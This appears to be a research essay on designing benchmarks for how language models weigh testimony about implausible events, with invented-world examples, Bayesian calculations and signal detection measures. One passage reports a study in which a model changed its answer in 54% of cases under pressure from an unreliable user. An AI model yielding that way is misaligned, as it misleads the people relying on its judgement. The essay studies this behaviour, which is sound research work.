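*Can LLMs Act as Historians?* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a harder test, ProHist-Bench. Historians wrote 400 questions about the examinations that selected China's officials for about 1,300 years, along with 10,891 marking criteria. On questions about terms, facts and historical reasoning, the best of 18 models scored 28 out of 100. The models were especially bad at reconciling conflicting accounts, the tested skill closest to weighing testimony, and most met only 2 to 12% of the criteria for it. But only 97 criteria covered this skill,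 the historians had discarded questions too contested to mark consistently, and the models date from 2025.

Other history benchmarks are further from the problem. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could answer like a writer from a given time and place between 1831 and 1930. *When Names Cross Scripts* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) asked whether two names in sources on the Mongol world belonged to the same person. None of these history benchmarks changes how physically plausible an event is while keeping the testimony the same. *Reasoning4Sciences* (Ferdinan, Koptyra and colleagues, 2026) found no reasoning model made specifically for history or archaeology, so there is little specialist work to build on.

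### The closest existing tests

*Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (Guan, 2026) came closer with an invented village where two people forecast a river's level each week. A log showed that one had been right in 18 of 20 weeks and the other in 10. One of them then endorsed either a natural or a spiritual explanation of a local event, for example that a summer fever came from goat pens or from the spirits of a burial ground. Six models rated the truth of each explanation from 0 to 100.

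In five of the models, a natural explanation gained 18 to 30 points when the better forecaster endorsed it instead of the worse one, while a spiritual explanation gained at most 6. Part of this gap may come from the scale rather than dismissiveness, because spiritual explanations that nobody endorsed started between 0 and 7. An endorsement with a likelihood ratio of 3 should raise a claim at 50% by 25 points, to 75%, but a claim at 4% by only 7 points, to 11%.

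Guan therefore added a version in which the model played a villager in a world where spirits exist. Spiritual explanations now started between 26 and 63, and the gap remained in four of the five models. However, the models may only have been acting the part of a believer. Neither version had a correct answer, because the story did not establish whether skill at forecasting rivers is evidence about spirits. Each explanation also had at most one backer, so the experiment could not show how models combine several reports.

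Other tests have correct answers but vary plausibility little or not at all. In *Resist and Update* (2026), Yang and Yeung hid which of two equally likely states was true and told the model how reliable each witness was, so they could calculate the exact posterior. They scored models both for resisting pressure and for accepting evidence, so a model that never changed its answer could not do well. Qwen2.5-7B changed its answer in 98% of cases when the evidence reversed. But it also changed its answer in 54% of cases when the only reason to do so was a user who, according to the prompt, was right no more often than chance.

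The prior probability in those problems was always 50%. Shao and colleagues used priors of 25%, 50% and 75% in their exact-posterior problems, all far higher than the prior for a report of an impossible event. Zhang and colleagues varied reliability, independence and evidence quality together, but not plausibility. No published test seems to vary physical plausibility and testimony together and also have a correct answer.

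### Invented worlds with a correct answer

Such a test could start with invented worlds whose rules the prompt states in full. Imagine a valley with one bridge, and three claims about it:

- **Ordinary:** 400 carts crossed the bridge on market day. Records show that this happens on one market day in five, so the prior is 20%.
- **Missing mechanism:** lights moved under the water at night. The stated chance is 20% before anyone considers the cause. If such lights were real, there is a 90% chance that people would have explained them by now, and they have not. This cuts the odds from 1 to 4 to 1 to 40, a prior of 2.4%.
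- **Known obstacle:** 6,000 carts crossed in one day. A survey says that the bridge can carry only 600. There is a 1% chance that the survey is wrong and, if it is, a 10% chance that 6,000 carts crossed. The prior is 0.1%.

The researchers would then vary the reliability, number and independence of the reports. Suppose a good source reports an event 80% of the time if it happened and 4% of the time if it did not, a likelihood ratio of 20. For a poor source, the figures are 80% and 40%, a ratio of 2. The model sees one report, three reports from separate observers, or three reports of which two are copied from the first. These choices give 18 combinations, each with a correct answer.

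| Reports | Ordinary | Missing mechanism | Known obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 2.4% | 0.1% |
| One good source, reported once or three times | 83% | 33% | 2% |
| Three independent good sources | 99.95% | 99.5% | 89% |
| One poor source, reported once or three times | 33% | 5% | 0.2% |
| Three independent poor sources | 67% | 17% | 0.8% |

The last column can reveal both failures. A model that still gives the 6,000 carts a probability of 2% after three independent good reports is dismissive, and one that gives 89% after three copies of a single report is credulous. The researchers could also ask the model how likely the survey is to be wrong. Its answer should rise from 1% to about 89% after three independent good reports. A model that accepted the crossing but still trusted the survey would be inconsistent.

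Each strange claim also needs an ordinary counterpart with the same prior. A cart losing two wheels on the bridge would work if that happens on one day in a thousand. The same reports should change a model's confidence in both claims equally. If its confidence changes less for the 6,000 carts, the model is counting their implausibility twice, once in the prior and again when it weighs the reports.

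The prompt must say how many people could have reported the event, since three reports from three observers are stronger evidence than three reports from three hundred observers. The researchers should also check, in a separate conversation, that the model can tell which claims break a stated rule. One reason for this check is that in the experiments in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, a 2025 paper, the probabilities that models gave to sentences did not reliably separate impossible events from improbable ones, partly because models gave an impossible sentence a higher probability when its words fitted the topic.

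### Leaving the common source for the model to find

A harder version would replace the statement about who copied whom with whole documents, such as letters, toll records and news sheets. The copies would contain clues, perhaps an odd figure or a spelling mistake shared with the original. Some copies should be reworded, because Kawada and Kellis found that most models already discount exact repetition heavily.

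Some sets should contain misleading similarities, such as two independent letters that both use the bridge's official title. Chen and Zhang show how strongly such similarities can mislead models. Their benchmark tested five models on five pairs of different people with identical names. Given only the names, the models got none of the 25 answers right. With evidence from the sources, they got 24 right and declined to answer once. Adding names to descriptions also made Qwen3-8B wrongly merge ten pairs of people it had correctly told apart from the descriptions alone.

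An exact answer is possible only if the clues establish who copied whom, or if the prompt states how often independent writers would share such details. The researchers could run each set of accounts a second time with the copying stated, and a third time with a rule for counting copies. If a model improves in the second run, it had failed to detect the common source. A model that improves only in the third had detected the source, or could have, but did not account for it when weighing the testimony.

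To test a full research assistant, researchers could spread the documents over a small searchable web and record which ones it opened. They would compare its answer with two correct posteriors, one based on the documents it opened and the other on all the documents available. An assistant that matches only the first weighs evidence well but stops searching too soon.

### Real cases and how to choose them

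Tests set in invented worlds show whether a model can combine the numbers it is given, but a historian has to estimate those numbers. The test therefore also needs real reports that later evidence settled, half of them vindicated and half refuted. Each half should include some reports that faced a known obstacle and some that only lacked a known mechanism. Otherwise a model could score well by rejecting every report that faced an obstacle, because many famous reports that were later vindicated, such as those of stones falling from the sky, lacked only a mechanism.

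Famous cases are a biased sample, so researchers should list every strange report in one archive or journal over a fixed period, and look up the outcomes only afterwards. The model should see only documents from before each dispute ended, because later accounts tend to emphasize whichever clue proved decisive.

Models may also remember how a case ended. Underwood and colleagues checked for memorized texts by removing obscure names from passages in 16 of their books and asking four models to fill the gaps. The models got none of the 240 answers right. That check would not be enough here, because a model can know the outcome of a famous dispute without knowing any document word for word. Changing the names, places and dates would help. Researchers could then show the model the disguised claim without any testimony. If the model already gives a confident and correct verdict, or can name the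 original, the case is measuring the model's memory.

Some cases are hard to disguise. For decades, many scientists doubted sailors' reports of enormous single waves, until an instrument on a North Sea platform measured one of about 26 metres in 1995. Any current model has been trained on text that confirms such waves exist, but a model trained only on old texts could still be tested on the case. Underwood and colleagues evaluated one such model, Talkie, whose training text stops around 1930. Models of this kind did best when the researchers measured which answers the models assigned the highest probability, but they were much worse than commercial models at writing their own answers. A wrong answer from such a model might therefore reflect weak reasoning rather than poor judgement of testimony.

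Researchers could test the models on reports that nobody has settled yet, so that neither memory of the outcome nor hindsight affects the results. They could record the models' probabilities now and score them when the evidence comes in, though for some reports that could take decades.

### Asking for probabilities

The model should give a probability before it sees any report and again after each one. Jhang (2026) did something similar with everyday scenes in *Hearsay or Fact?*. For example, wet ground and open umbrellas suggest rain, but less strongly if there is a water festival nearby. Across 15 setups, the models moved in the right direction by 16 to 29 points on average. The dataset records only the right direction, not how far the models should have moved, so the invented worlds need exact answers.

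Jhang asked for the earlier and later probabilities in separate conversations. This matters because a number that a model has already written can influence the next one. In *DualStake*, Xu, Liang and colleagues (2026) asked small search agents to state their confidence after each retrieval and again after answering. The final figure largely followed the one before it and was a less accurate guide to whether the answer was right.

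Answers also bunched at the extremes, where further evidence can hardly change them. Asking for five weighted estimates and averaging them reduced the bunching in all of Jhang's setups, but usually also made the shifts smaller. For very improbable claims, asking for odds may be better, since a model that answers in whole percentages cannot distinguish 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 10,000.

Two models can also give the same probability but update it differently when new evidence arrives. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) describes models of 8 to 12 billion parameters that read a summary of earlier observations. The models gave the summary the weight of a few dozen observations, whether it covered 8 or 64. The test should therefore end with an opposing report. If the model has correctly reached 89% for the 6,000 carts, a denial with a likelihood ratio of 1/20 should lower that to 29%.

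### Measuring each shift

The most direct score compares the shift in a model's log-odds (the logarithm of its odds) with the correct shift. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by the likelihood ratio, and taking logarithms turns this multiplication into addition, so the correct shift is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, whatever the prior. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) also measures changes of belief independently of the model's prior.

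If a model raises its probability for the 6,000 carts from 0.1% to 10%, it multiplies the odds by 111, a shift of 2.05 in base-10 logarithms. Three independent good reports should multiply the odds by 8,000, a shift of 3.90, so the model would be too dismissive, moving only about half as far as it should. Three copies of one good report should multiply the odds by only 20, a shift of 1.30, so the same answer would be too credulous, moving more than one and a half times as far as it should.

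For real cases, where nobody knows the correct shift, researchers can use the Brier score, the average squared difference between the model's probability and the outcome (1 if the claim is true, 0 if it is false). Lower scores are better. A model that gives 10% to a claim that turns out to be true scores 0.81 on that claim, and one that always answers 50% scores 0.25.

The score means little for a single case, and it hardly distinguishes between small probabilities. For a false claim, answers of 0.1% and 2% both score less than 0.001, although the odds differ by a factor of 20.

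### Separating discernment from a general leaning

Neither measure separates discernment from a general leaning towards belief or doubt. Signal detection theory does. For discernment it uses d′, or z(H) − z(F), the measure that Basta and colleagues applied to users' corrections. Here, H is the share of true reports that a model accepts, and F is the share of false reports that it accepts. The leaning has its own measure, the criterion c, for which Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, give the standard formula:

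c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

When half the reports are true and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the criterion is negative if a model accepts reports too readily and positive if it doubts them too readily.

Suppose that two models each judge 100 true and 100 false reports of implausible events.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True reports accepted | 80 | 30 |
| False reports accepted | 60 | 10 |
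| Correct verdicts | 120 of 200 (60%) | 120 of 200 (60%) |
| d′ | 0.84 − 0.25 = 0.59 | −0.52 + 1.28 = 0.76 |
| Criterion | −0.55 | +0.90 |

Both models are right 60% of the time, but A is credulous and B is dismissive. Removing these biases, with a criterion of 0 and the same d′, would only raise A's accuracy to about 62% and B's to about 65%. Their main weakness is poor discernment, which a warning to be more sceptical or more open-minded would not fix.

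B seems to discern slightly better, but 200 reports are too few to establish this, since d′ differs by only 0.17, with a standard error of about 0.29. The criterion differs by 1.45, with a standard error of 0.14, so a test of this size could show clearly which way each model leans. Confirming such a small difference in discernment would take more than a thousand reports of each kind.

Dong and colleagues found a real pair like this in a benchmark that tests whether models call a software tool when they should. Gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had almost the same accuracy (65% and 64%) when cases that needed the tool and cases that didn't were weighted equally. Gemma rarely called the tool even when it should have, and Phi usually called it whether it should have or not. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) reports that common measures of calibration can hide such differences too. It also found that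 temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, changes both discernment and leaning, so researchers should keep it fixed.

A model's criterion can't be judged on its own, because the right amount of doubt depends on what share of the reports are true. If only one strange report in a hundred were true, even Model B would accept too many. Out of 10,000 reports, it would accept 30 true ones and 990 false ones. The prompt should therefore state the share of true reports. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of whether models can recognize AI-written text, included a sentence saying that 20%, 50% or 80% of the texts came from AI. According to signal detection theory, changing the stated share should shift the criterion but not d′, so varying it also tests whether the theory fits the model.

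The invented worlds allow a better solution. Dong and colleagues calculated how strongly the evidence favoured "yes" on each question, with the boundary between "yes" and "no" fixed at zero, and fitted a curve to the models' answers. Here, the natural logarithm of the correct posterior odds, L, could measure the strength of the evidence:

P(accept) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(L − τ)))

The slope a measures discernment, and τ is the point at which the model accepts half of the claims. For a sound reader, τ is 0. If τ is 2, the model accepts most claims only when their correct probability is above 88%. Fitting a separate curve to each kind of claim would show which kinds the model doubts too much. A τ of 2 for every kind would mean that it is cautious in general, whereas a τ of 0 for ordinary claims and 2 for known obstacles would mean that it is too skeptical only of implausible claims.

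### Contested priors, wording and vague answers

In real cases, experts may disagree about the prior, the likelihood ratio or both. The test's designers could ask several experts for estimates and accept any answer within the range these imply. Where the range runs from improbable to probable, a good assistant would explain that the verdict depends on the prior. *Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (2026) notes that scholars still dispute many events and that a model acting as judge cannot fully replace expert historians. Gao and colleagues left out the most contested questions, while Chen and Zhang put cases that experts had not resolved into a separate set. A separate set is the better choice here because experts often dispute strange reports.

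Small changes in wording can also affect the results. In 13 of Jhang's 15 setups, models moved 2 to 9 points less when a piece of information began with "Someone said that" instead of "Here is something else you learned". Hearsay deserves less weight, so a smaller shift is reasonable. But in several setups the models also moved in the wrong direction more often, which is harder to justify.

Some models are biased towards one answer word. Dong and colleagues asked 16 models whether using a tool was wise and, in other versions of the question, whether it was a mistake. Four models that had seemed biased against acting were mainly biased towards the word "no". Researchers testing how models weigh testimony should therefore ask both whether the event happened and whether the report is false.

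The vocabulary of a claim also affects which source models find credible. In another experiment, Guan attributed deliberately meaningless statements to a physicist or a spiritual leader. Most models found the spiritual leader more credible when the statements used New Age language, but favoured the physicist when they used words such as "entropy". The test should describe each event in several styles, so that researchers don't mistake a model's reaction to style for a judgement about physics. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly recommends varying a source's authority separately from how persuasively it writes.

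A research assistant can also avoid every penalty by writing that the sources differ and that more research is needed. The *Matura* essays show that a fluent text can easily earn full marks whatever it concludes. One remedy is to give the report to several readers who have not seen the model's own probability estimate, and ask them what probability the report implies for the event. If their answers range from 20% to 80%, the report is too vague. If they agree on 50% when the model's estimate was 5%, the report conceals that estimate. The test should still include cases where the evidence is evenly balanced, because declining to decide is then correct.

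### Comparing models with historians

Models' scores are easier to interpret alongside those of trained people. The *Matura* comparison used school-leavers. Gao and colleagues used about 20 history professors and doctoral students, some of whom could consult references. The models matched the historians fairly well on historical reasoning but were far behind those with references on terms and facts. A test of testimony should likewise give historians the same documents as the models, and include people who know the relevant physics or engineering, since few historians could check the load on a bridge.

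Historians cannot forget a document as a model can, so each should see only one version of a case, assigned at random. Many historians rarely express their beliefs as numbers, so they would need practice, and the researchers should also collect their written verdicts. In the invented worlds, the exact answer would be the standard for both the models and the historians. In the real cases, the researchers would compare the models' answers with the historians' but would not treat the historians' answers as the truth, because experts have been both too credulous and too dismissive in the past.

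Having models play the historians would be cheaper, but Guan found that models didn't reproduce how testimony changed people's beliefs, which this test would need to measure. The models answered as particular people from an earlier survey, using those people's descriptions of themselves. At the start, they matched the people's average confidence in religious beliefs. After a trusted expert called the explanation for a belief "a mystery", the real people's confidence fell by 0.61 points on a seven-point scale, while the models' confidence changed by between −0.25 and +0.09.
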